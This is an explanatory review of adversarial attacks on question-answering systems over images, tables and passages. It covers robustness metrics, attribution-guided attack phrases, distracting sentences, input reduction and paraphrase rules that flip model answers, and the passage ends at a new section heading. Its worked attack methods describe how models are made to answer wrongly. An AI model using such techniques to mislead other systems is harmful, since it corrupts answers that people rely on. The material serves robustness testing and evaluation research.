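# Adversarial question answering over images, tables and passages: how attacks differ

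## Three kinds of question answering and what counts as an attack

In question answering, an AI system receives a question in ordinary language, along with evidence such as an image, a table or a passage of text, and returns an answer. An adversarial attack changes the question or the evidence so that the system answers wrongly, although a person would still answer correctly. Researchers mostly use such attacks to test whether a system reads the evidence or relies on patterns in wording that usually lead to the right answer, since a system can score well on an ordinary test set either way.

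A small invented example will serve for all three kinds of evidence. Three nations compete at a games, with this result:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Estmark | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Suvania | 4 | 6 | 9 |

A newspaper passage might give the same facts: "Norland came home with nine gold medals, four silver and six bronze. Estmark took seven gold, eight silver and five bronze. Suvania won four gold, six silver and nine bronze." A photograph of the stadium scoreboard might also show them. In each case the question is "Which nation won the most gold medals?" and the answer is Norland. Estmark won more medals overall, 20 to Norland's 19, so a system that ignores the word "gold" could easily answer Estmark.

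Each task has a standard dataset. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and ten million answers for visual question answering (VQA), which means answering questions about images. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, a set of 22,033 questions about Wikipedia tables. Many of the questions require comparison or arithmetic. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 100,000 reading comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a stretch of text in the passage.

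### How the evidence reaches the model

A model receives a photograph as numbers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text together, shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture becomes 338,688 numbers, and each number can change slightly without anybody noticing. An encoder then turns the numbers into features. According to the survey *Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), some encoders divide the image into a grid and others first detect objects. Newer ones cut the picture into small patches, which a model can process alongside the words of the question.

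A table cell has meaning only through its row and column header. The 9 above counts Norland's gold medals because it is in the "Norland" row and the "Gold" column. Some systems flatten the table into text, row by row with separators, and feed it to a language model. Others write a program. For the medal question, this could be a database query that sorts the rows by the Gold column, largest first, and returns the nation at the top. The query gives the same answer whatever the order of the rows, but the system may fail to write it if someone renames the column "First places". Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that no text format for flattened tables works best across datasets and models, and that many systems now read tables as images.

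A passage is a sequence of words, which the model splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Early systems for SQuAD estimated where in the passage the answer started and ended, then copied the text between those points rather than composing an answer.

For years, each task had its own kind of system. A typical VQA system joined an image encoder to a question encoder and often picked its answer from a fixed list. *RobuT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traces table systems through several generations, from parsers that translated questions into the database language SQL, through models with special pre-training on tables, to general language models that see only a few worked examples. *TAPAS* (2020), from the middle generation, selects cells or returns a number without writing a query. For images, developers increasingly attached a vision encoder to an existing language model, with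 an adapter to map image features into the form the language model uses for words. A single vision-language model can now attempt the medal question from the photograph, the table or the passage. Much of the literature on attacks predates such models, and a figure measured on a 2017 reading system can't be used as an estimate for a 2026 model, though anyone can run the same attack again.

### Valid and close

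NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes adversarial examples as test inputs that resemble the original but change the model's prediction. Question answering needs a more careful definition. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines an adversary that takes a passage, a question and an answer and returns a new version of the three. A person must judge the answer it returns correct for the new passage and question, and the new example must be in some sense close to the original.

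The first condition allows the correct answer to change. If someone swaps the gold counts of Norland and Estmark, the correct answer becomes Estmark, and the example is a fair test as long as the answer key changes too. Most attacks don't change the answer, so the attacker doesn't have to work out a new one.

Closeness is harder to measure for text than for images. An attacker changing pixels can add up the changes in their values, or take the largest single change, and keep the result under a limit so that a person still sees the same scoreboard. Words have no comparable measure. Replacing "most" with "fewest" changes only one word, but it changes the answer from Norland to Suvania. Rewriting the question as "Who topped the gold count?" keeps only the word "gold" and leaves the answer unchanged. NIST attributes the difficulty to text being discrete, whereas images are continuous, and to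 the need to preserve meaning.

Shuffling a table's rows may move every cell without changing what a reader learns from it, but typing a 1 in front of Estmark's 7 changes the winner. For words and cells, it therefore makes more sense to define closeness by a list of permitted edits than by a distance. Even permitted edits have exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled tables for RobuT, a benchmark of table attacks, they left out questions such as "what is the last region listed on the table?", whose answer depends on the order. Tilting a photograph raises the same problem for a question about whether a squirrel is climbing up.

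An adversarial change must be irrelevant to the answer, but it can be visible to people. Yigit and Amasyali (2023), in *From Text to Multimodal*, describe adversarial changes to a question as usually invisible to humans. That description fits changes to pixels but is misleading for text, where any reader can see an added sentence or a reworded question.

### Too sensitive, or too stable

A model can fail such a test in two opposite ways. One is oversensitivity, in which the answer changes although the meaning has not. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, a picture with the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?", and the model answered yes. When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, wrapping the lost strip round to the other side, the model answered no.

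Overstability is the reverse problem, in which the meaning changes but the model behaves as if it had not. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question of which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880. The passage gives Prague. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. Prague is still right, because the new sentence is about a different man and a different year. A model that now answers "Chicago" has treated that sentence as though it were about Tesla. The distracting sentences in AddSent, their main attack, exploit this weakness.

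Jia and Liang present the two failures as a difference between fields, with image classifiers reacting to meaningless noise and reading systems overlooking changes in meaning. The contrast is useful, but it partly reflects what people could build at the time. The textual counterpart of pixel noise is a paraphrase, and Jia and Liang avoided paraphrases because programs could not reliably reword text without changing its meaning. Eight years later, Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write them. Rewording the butterfly question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" also flipped the answer to no, so a model may be oversensitive to words as well as pixels. The distinction between the two failures also matters when choosing a defense, because training a model to disregard small changes should help with the butterflies but could easily make the confusion over Tesla worse.

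### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and parameters. This helps greatly with images, because the attacker can compute the gradient (how the model's error would respond to a slight change in each pixel) and adjust all the pixels at once to increase the error. The gradient helps less with words, because the attacker can't move a word a hundredth of the way from "gold" to "silver".

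A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only its final answer. It uses the term gray-box for cases of partial knowledge. Jia and Liang's attacks on SQuAD use no gradients, but they need different amounts of access to the model. One adds a sentence without querying the model, another tries up to five sentences and keeps the most damaging, and a third makes thousands of queries and needs the model's probabilities over answers. An attacker who cannot query the target much may build the example against a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

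### Keeping score

Take $N$ questions, where question $q_i$ comes with evidence $e_i$ and correct answer $a_i$, and let $f$ be the model. A scoring function $v$ compares the model's answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something between for partial credit. Accuracy is the average score on the original questions:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big(a_i,\,f(e_i,q_i)\big)$$

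Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the attack, with primes for the altered versions:

$$\text{Adversarial accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v\big(a'_i,\,f(e'_i,q'_i)\big)$$

Robustness accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues report for tables, looks only at questions the model could answer in the first place:

$$\text{Robustness accuracy}=\frac{\text{number right both before and after}}{\text{number right before}}$$

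Now suppose a model answers ten questions in their original form and again under two variants, A and B:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Variant A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Variant B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Under variant A the model gets six right, so adversarial accuracy is 60%. One of those six is question 9, which it originally got wrong and now gets right probably by luck. The model still gets only five of the original eight right, so robustness accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%.

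The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. In one RobuT test, annotators split table columns into several, such as "Score" into "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score". The accuracy of TAPEX, a model pre-trained for tables, fell from 61.2% to 47.8%, while that of GPT-3, a general language model, fell from 43.1% to 37.4%. TAPEX was still well ahead after the attack, but GPT-3 kept a larger share of its correct answers, with a robustness accuracy of 81.4% against 71.4% for TAPEX. The TAPEX figures also imply that about four questions in 100 went from wrong to right, like question 9 above.

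Partial credit adds a further complication because $v$ differs from task to task, so a ten-point drop need not mean the same thing on two datasets. For VQA, ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns the number of people who gave it divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, according to the *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017). If seven people wrote "Norland" and two wrote "Estmark", an attack that changes the model's answer from "Norland" to "Estmark" lowers its score by only a third of a point. SQuAD results usually use F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Norland", then "Norland team" scores two thirds because half its words are right and none are missing. Table datasets with short answers are mostly scored by exact match, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this can mark "Jan 1" wrong where the key has "01-01".

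### The worst of several variants

Researchers often try many variants of each question. Under worst-case scoring, a question counts as correct only if the model answers every variant correctly. In the table above, the model scores 60% on variant A and 60% on variant B, but it answers only questions 1 to 4 correctly under both, so its worst-case score is 40%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on degraded images, uses the term differently. It defines the worst-case drop as the largest fall in average accuracy under any one of 133 settings. In the example, that drop is from 80% to 60% with either variant.

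When scoring is question by question, adding variants can only lower the result, even if the model does not change. For example, if a model answers any single variant correctly 95% of the time and its errors are random, it would answer all the variants correctly on 77% of questions with five variants each, but on only 25% with 27 each.

Real errors cluster on particular questions, so the decline is gentler than it would be with independent errors, and by how much has to be measured. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a test of three vision-language models with eight wordings of a question about an object's colour. On average, a rewording gave the same outcome as the original 93.9% of the time, and all eight wordings agreed in 81.7% of cases, compared with about 64% if errors were independent. These figures measure agreement, not correctness. Rosenfeld and colleagues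 applied 27 changes to each image, including small shifts, crops, rotations and overlaid text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one benchmark, a single change altered the answer 7% of the time, and 36% of images had at least one altered answer, compared with 86% if errors were independent. Both 7% and 36% describe the model fairly, but neither can be compared with a worst-of-five score from another study, because they cover one change and 27 changes respectively.

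People also lose points under this kind of scoring. Jia and Liang's human readers scored 92.6 F1 on the original SQuAD passages and 79.5 when only the worst result over up to five altered passages counted. They scored 89.2 with one altered passage chosen at random. Roughly ten of the thirteen lost points came from giving people several chances to make a mistake, so a model's worst-case score should be compared with a human score from the same number of variants.

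## Question words that models ignore, and attacks built on them

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied one method to three question answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages. They measured which words of a question each system relied on, then used the results to make it fail. The image system, published by Vahid Kazemi and Ali Elqursh in 2017, picked its answer from the 3,000 most common ones in its training data. It scored 61.1% on the first VQA dataset, where the best system at the time scored 66.7%. The table system, Neural Programmer, turned each question into a short program and scored 33.5% on WikiTableQuestions. The reading system, by Yu and colleagues, had the best score on SQuAD at the time, an F1 of 84.6.

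The researchers changed only the inputs and did not retrain the image system. When they asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking.

### Giving each word a score

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a model's answer. To compute it, Mudrakarta and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the real input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$. If $F$ is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer, the score of input $i$ is

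$$\text{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral follows a straight line from the baseline ($\alpha=0$) to the real input ($\alpha=1$). At each point, the gradient measures how much a slight change in input $i$ would change the probability. The formula averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the real and baseline values of input $i$. For question answering, the baseline is an empty question, with padding values in place of the words. The image, table or passage stays the same, so the scores measure only what the question adds to the evidence.

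Suppose a photograph shows a yellow flower and the question is just "What color?" Let $x_1$ stand for "what" and $x_2$ for "color", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). (In a real model each word is a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum over the list.) Let the probability of "yellow" be

$$F(x_1,x_2) = 0.2 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_1x_2$$

With no question, the photograph alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.2. With both words the probability is 0.9. On the straight line from one to the other, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $\alpha$, so

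$$\text{IG}_{\text{what}} = \int_0^1 0.2\,\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.1 \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{color}} = \int_0^1 (0.5 + 0.2\,\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.6$$

The scores add up to 0.7, the same as the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Scores from deleting one word at a time lack it. Deleting "what" lowers the probability by 0.2 and deleting "color" lowers it by 0.7, a total of 0.9, because each deletion removes the 0.2 that the words only contribute together. Integrated Gradients splits that 0.2 evenly between them.

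A low attribution score doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. All the credit goes to $x_1$ because it is smaller than $x_2$ along the whole line from baseline to input, yet setting $x_2$ to zero would reduce the output to zero. Any claim that a model ignores a word therefore needs a second test, which deletes or replaces the word and checks whether the answer changes. Mudrakarta and colleagues ran several such tests.

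### How few words are enough

For the main test, they ranked every word in the vocabulary by how often it had the highest score in its question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every validation question and measured accuracy again. If "color" is the only word kept, "What color is the flower?" becomes "color", and "How many dogs are there?" becomes empty.

With no words, the image system kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, answering about 27 questions in 100 correctly. With "color" alone, it kept more than half. The other words in the top six were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the system uses such words to determine the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then picks an answer of that type to suit the image.

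The word "color" adds little to the system's accuracy. With no question words at all, the system keeps 44.3% of its original accuracy, and adding "color" raises this to 50%, a gain of only about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers also conclude that the system relies largely on the image, but the test doesn't quite establish this, because the image was always present and a system that answered "yes" to everything would also get some questions right. A run with a blank image would have shown whether the system was using the image or just giving default answers.

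Neural Programmer needed five entries from its list to keep more than half of its accuracy: the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and a marker that the system adds to a question when part of the question matches the table. The system also kept a set of scores for how well each column matches the question. If the researchers computed those scores from the full question, the model still received some information from the deleted words.

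### Programs chosen from the table alone

A Neural Programmer program has four operators, each applied to a column. For a real medal table and the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the system produced "reset", "prev", "first" and "print". The first two together drop the last row, "first" takes the top remaining row, and "print" returns the nation in it. None of these operators finds a maximum. The answer was right because the table listed nations in order of gold medals, and reordering the rows exposes this dependence.

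In the attributions for the system's choice of "first", the word "gold" contributed 0.98 and the column-matching scores 1.96, while "most" contributed −0.62. With the smaller scores included, the total is 0.99, so the probability of "first" must have risen from about zero with an empty question to about one with the real question. The word "most" counted against "first", as it should, so the system did not simply ignore it, but "gold" and the column match outweighed it.

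With the empty question, the system had chosen "max" in that position. Mudrakarta and colleagues call the program produced by an empty question the table's default program, since it depends only on the table. They list default programs for 320 tables, and two programs account for 177 of them. One finds a maximum. The other drops the last row first, and the column names that trigger it include "rank", "total", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "nation". Dropping the last row is often sensible, because many medal tables end with a row of totals, which any search for a maximum would return. But the system reacts to the column names and can't tell whether a totals row is there. The small medal table from the previous section has no such row, so a program that began by dropping the last row would lose Suvania and could never find which nation won the fewest gold medals.

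On average, 36.9% of the operators that the system selected for real questions matched the default program. Some of that overlap is harmless, because all but three of the 320 default programs end in "print", as must any correct program whose answer is the content of a cell. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap for a system that always selected correct programs.

### Phrases that add nothing to the question

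The attacks are based on the scores. If a system relies on "many" and "not" wherever they occur, adding a phrase that contains them should affect its answers even when the phrase doesn't change what is being asked. The researchers wrote such phrases by hand and attached them to every validation question. As a control, they did the same with phrases whose words had low scores. The table gives accuracy with each phrase in front of the question.

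| Phrase | Images (61.1% without a phrase) | Tables (33.5% without a phrase) |
|---|---|---|
| in not many words | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% | 20.6% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% | not used |
| if its all the same | not used | 21.8% |
| one way or another | not used | 23.5% |
| **All attack phrases combined** | **19%** | **3.3%** |
| tell me (control) | 51.3% | not used |
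| answer this (control) | 55.7% | not used |
| answer this for me (control) | 49.8% | not used |
| please answer (control) | not used | 32.3% |
| do you know (control) | not used | 31.2% |
| **All control phrases combined** | **46.9%** | **27.1%** |

The combined rows use worst-case scoring, so a question counts as wrong if any one phrase causes a wrong answer. For tables, the researchers also tried each phrase after the question, and every phrase lowered accuracy more there. "In not a lot of words" cut accuracy to 10.0% in that position.

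In Neural Programmer, "not" tends to trigger the operators "next", "last" and "min", and "same" also triggers "next", so the phrase "if its all the same" can make the program select the wrong row. For the image system, a single attack phrase cut accuracy to 32–36%, not far above the 27% it reached without a question.

The control phrases also lowered scores, and most were shorter than the attack phrases, so some of the damage might come from length alone. But the choice of words clearly matters a great deal. The control phrase "answer this for me" and the attack phrase "in not many words" both have four words, but the control lowered the image system's score by 11.3 points and the attack lowered it by 28.6.

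Finding these phrases requires white-box access, because Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients. Using them requires no access at all.

### Replacing the subject and deleting small words

The added phrases showed that the image system was oversensitive, but it was also overstable. The researchers took questions that it had answered correctly and replaced the subject with a noun that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". On average over ten nouns, 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. Reliance on a few generic words can explain both failures, because the system keeps its answer when the subject changes but those words remain, and changes it for no good reason when similar words are added.

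This test is more a diagnosis than an attack in Jia and Liang's sense, because a question such as "What color is the childhood?" has no correct answer. A person would object to the question, but the system could only choose one of its 3,000 answers. The researchers also did not report a comparison with high-scoring nouns, which would show how many answers change when the new subject is a word the system responds to.

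To attack Neural Programmer, the researchers deleted words that normally carry little content. The model answered "what ethnicity is at the top?" correctly because "at" triggered the operator "next", and it answered incorrectly without that word. Deleting a hand-picked list of such words lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. This attack is closer to ordinary use than the others, because people type shortened questions like "top ethnicity" into search boxes. It is also fairly weak, perhaps because the list left out the strongest triggers, such as "many", "number", "not" and "after". The researchers kept "after" deliberately because a question like "who ranked right after turkey?" needs it.

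### Attribution and distracting sentences

For passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues tested whether attribution could predict when AddSent, Jia and Liang's attack with distracting sentences, would work. They didn't shorten the questions or attach phrases to them.

A first look at 100 examples suggested that a sentence added to the passage is more likely to fool the system if it contains the question's high-scoring words. In the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", "Australia" had a high score. An added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool the system. The system gave the wrong answer when "Australia" was put back into the sentence and the sentence was placed at the start of the passage.

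They then tested the rule on 1,000 cases that the system had originally answered correctly, and the added sentence fooled it in 508 of them. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest, so the success rates were 37% and 60%. In their introduction, the researchers describe attacks as 50% more likely to succeed when the sentence includes the important nouns, but these rates make success 62% more likely (60 divided by 37 is 1.62). The totals also imply that a high-scoring word was missing in about 400 of the 1,000 cases.

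This is good evidence that attribution helps to predict the outcome, though it doesn't isolate the cause. A sentence that lacks an important word from the question also tends to share fewer words with the question overall, and greater overlap might make a distraction more effective regardless of attribution scores. A comparison with sentences that lack a low-scoring noun would have settled this. The researchers also show five failed attacks that succeeded once they restored the important words. In three of the five, including the one about Australia, they also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, so the restored word may not fully explain the success. They don't report how often this stronger attack succeeds.

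### Comparing the three results

The combined phrases left the image system with 31% of its original accuracy and Neural Programmer, the table system, with 10%. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three kinds of evidence by fragility, because the worst-case figure for tables covers four phrases in two positions, while the one for images covers three phrases in one position.

Two of the phrases were put before the question for both systems, which allows a fairer comparison. With "in not many words", the image system kept 53% of its accuracy and the table system kept 47%. With "in not a lot of words", they kept 58% and 61%. On these figures, neither system is consistently weaker, and most of the apparent gap between them comes from the number of attempts.

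The contrast between attack phrases and controls is more reliable. On tables, two of the attack phrases reduced accuracy to 5.6%, while the two control phrases together left it at 27.1%. Since the number of phrases is the same, the difference of more than 21 points comes from their wording.

The study also tested only one system for each kind of evidence. Neural Programmer's trouble with "not" may come from its particular set of operators, and a table system of another design might not share it. There is no comparable figure for passages, because the 60% success rate comes from an attack that changes the evidence rather than the question. The study shows that attribution can expose a weakness in all three systems, but it can't show which kind of evidence is easiest to attack.

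### Shortening questions until little is left

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) fills part of the gap for passages. Its method, input reduction, shortens each question separately. It estimates how much the model's confidence would fall without each word and removes the word that matters least, repeating this as long as the answer stays the same. It tries several removal orders to find the shortest version. The paper applies the method to DrQA, a SQuAD system, and to the same Kazemi and Elqursh image system, leaving the passage or image unchanged.

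The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD and 2.30 for VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and DrQA still gave the right answer, the Colorado Springs experiments. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It is surprising how short the questions became and how little confidence the models lost, but the unchanged answers prove nothing in themselves because the method guarantees them.

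People did much worse on the shortened questions. Their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. Because people could still answer that many VQA questions with hardly any of the question left, some of what looks like a model ignoring the question must be due to answers that anyone could guess from the picture.

In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the passage named the practice grounds of two teams. The first word deleted was "Broncos". Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model kept its answer and stayed about 90% confident over the next several deletions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about a question that makes no sense.

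They also found that importance scores can change abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Those scores came from deleting words one at a time, not from Integrated Gradients, but the example is still a reason not to treat any single set of scores as a stable account of what a model uses.

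As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on shortened questions along with correct answers on normal ones. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. The average shortened question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words for SQuAD but only from 2.30 to 2.87 for VQA, so the training helped the SQuAD model much more. Training on randomly shortened questions did not bring this improvement.

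### Questions from blind people

VizWiz is a dataset of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Many of the questions have no answer, often because the photograph doesn't show what the person wanted to know, and a system can reply "unanswerable". Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, computed attributions on one image system, wrote phrases from the high-scoring words, and tried the phrases on two other systems. These were Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and a system with the Kazemi and Elqursh design, retrained on VizWiz.

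The phrases also worked on Pythia, which scored 53% on the original questions and 42.3% with "in not many words" in front. A combination of two phrases lowered its score to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it scored on empty questions. The choice of words mattered less than it had in 2018. Pythia scored 46.3% with "answer this for me", four points higher than with "in not many words", while the gap between the same two phrases had been 17 points for the original image system.

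Pythia also failed differently. It labelled 58% of the original questions unanswerable, and 97% under the strongest attack. When Halbe replaced words in the questions so that their meaning changed, Pythia answered "unanswerable" in most cases. When about half the words were deleted, it gave that answer to 72% of questions. The overstability seen in 2018 did not recur, likely because training on questions without answers gives a model a suitable output for questions that make no sense. A wrong "unanswerable" is a nuisance for a blind user, but it is probably a safer mistake than confidently naming the wrong colour.

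### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 pattern only partly holds for current language models. They still often answer when a crucial word is missing, but they depend much more on content words.

In the closest parallel to the missing "Broncos", *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five language models on factual prompts, first complete and then without the words that identify the subject of the question. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the other 66.3%. Removing the words lowered the share of prompts answered correctly from 59.9% to 31.8%. The prompts came with no image, table or passage.

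Most recent work on deleting words aims to make prompts cheaper. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing "the" barely affected question answering but removing "a" harmed it, although "a" seems to carry just as little meaning. That recalls Neural Programmer's reliance on "at". In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, models usually gave the same answer after losing a third of the prompt, which the paper attributes to the content words still being there. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses attribution to decide which words to cut, and most models maintained their performance on four tasks after a 20% cut. If these models had relied mainly on words like "how" and "many", keeping the content words would not have been enough.

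*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) makes much larger cuts to prompts with worked examples. Using a procedure much like input reduction, it removes 65.3% of the characters on average without changing the meaning of the output. Worked examples are very repetitive, though, so this is weak evidence about how much can be cut from a single question.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) is closer to the stop-word test and includes yes/no questions about passages. It removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words from the entire prompt, including the passage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 77.0%, and GPT-4o's from 81.5% to 74.1%. Smaller open models lost more; Gemma-4-E4B fell from 71.2% to 55.6%. The two large models lost 7% and 9% of their original accuracy, compared with 15% for Neural Programmer in 2018, but the tasks and the deleted words differ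 too much for a close comparison.

Adeyemi and colleagues also tried prompts with only nouns, verbs and numbers, on which Sonnet scored 38.7%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so many of its replies must have contained no usable answer. The researchers had also lowered the limit on answer length from 400 tokens to 200 (it was 300 at the milder level), which makes it hard to tell whether the missing adjectives and small words caused the low score.

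Recent evidence for images is thinner and concerns the wording of complete questions. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) adds descriptive detail to questions without changing the right answer, which lowered the accuracy of three vision-language models in most cases. *Tinted Frames* (2026) finds that such models attend well to an image when a question is open-ended, and less well when it takes another form. Both results suggest that wording still affects answers in ways it shouldn't. Neither paper reports a model's score with an empty question, so neither provides a newer figure to compare with the 44.3% from 2018.

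## Rewording the question

A rewording attack changes the form of a question but not its meaning, and a system that then changes its answer is oversensitive. Questions about images, tables and passages are all in ordinary language, so researchers can run this attack on all three without changing the evidence. The attack also resembles everyday use, because two people rarely phrase a question the same way.

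### From one paraphrase to a general rule

The hard part is to produce rewordings automatically without changing what they mean. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used machine translation. They translated each question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which gives many candidate wordings, each with a probability. Let $P(x'|x)$ be the probability that question $x$ comes back as $x'$. These probabilities are not comparable between questions, because a question with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them. The researchers therefore divided by the probability that the original wording comes back:

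$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

Suppose a paraphrasing model returns one question unchanged with probability 0.10 and returns a certain paraphrase of it with probability 0.04. Another question has so many good wordings that these probabilities fall to 0.01 and 0.004. Both paraphrases score 0.4, the ratio of the two probabilities, although the second is one-tenth as probable as the first.

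A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008, a threshold the researchers derived from crowd workers' judgements. A paraphrase can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original wording and still pass. An equivalent paraphrase that changes the system's answer is an adversarial example. The attack is black-box because the search needs only the system's answers.

To find weaknesses that affect many questions rather than one, Ribeiro and colleagues turned paraphrases that had changed a model's answer into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" altered the answer, the candidate rules included replacing "what" with "which" everywhere or only before a noun. They kept a rule only if at least 90% of its rewrites counted as equivalent to the original questions. Replacing "what" everywhere fails this test because it produces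 questions like "Which is he doing?", but replacing it only before a noun passes.

The program then picks a small set of the remaining rules that together change as many answers as possible. Suppose rule A changes the answers to questions 1 to 5, rule B changes the answers to questions 2 to 5, and rule C changes the answers to questions 6 and 7. The program picks A and then C, because A already changes every answer that B does. A person then reviews the chosen rules and rejects any that change a question's meaning.

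### Flip rates for passages and images

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on BiDAF, a 2017 reading system for SQuAD, and on a 2016 image system that chooses among four answers. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each rule made wrong.

| Rule | Passages | Images |
|---|---|---|
| "What is" → "What's", and similar contractions | 2% | 3.3% |
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 1% | 3.9% |
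| "What was" → "So what was" | 2% | not listed |
| "What did" → "And what did" | 2% | not listed |
| "?" → "??" | 3% | not listed |
| "color" → "colour" | not listed | 2.2% |
| "Where is" → "Where's", and similar contractions | not listed | 2.1% |

Contractions and "which" cause errors in both systems, but more in the image system. Its training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so none started with "which". The scoring also differs, because an image system that chooses from four fixed options cannot get partial credit. When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", BiDAF's answer shrank from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct". Ribeiro and colleagues present this as a mistake, though the shorter answer would still get an F1 score of 57%.

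The percentages are also shares of all correct answers, including answers to questions that a rule doesn't change. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so the 3% for doubling it is close to the failure rate among the questions that rule alters. Far fewer questions contain "color". If one in ten did, the 2.2% would mean that the British spelling flipped 22% of the correct answers to those questions. A low flip rate can therefore hide a serious weakness on a small set of questions. The four image rules together flipped more than 10% of correct answers.

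The attack looks much stronger when it can search for a different paraphrase for each question. For 100 image questions that the system had answered correctly, crowd workers judged whether the best automatic paraphrase kept the meaning. In 36% of comparisons, the paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the answer. People who wrote their own rewordings, with ten attempts each, managed this in 34%. When people chose from the program's five best paraphrases, the figure rose to 45%. These rates are higher than the 2–4% for single rules because the attacker had several chances at each question, as in worst-case scoring.

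People were much worse at finding general rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for the image system. These rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers, while the automatic rules that the same people accepted flipped 14.2%. Human review was still necessary, because on average they accepted fewer than nine of the 20 automatic rules for images. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turns "What is on?" into "What is in?"

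### Rewriting questions about tables

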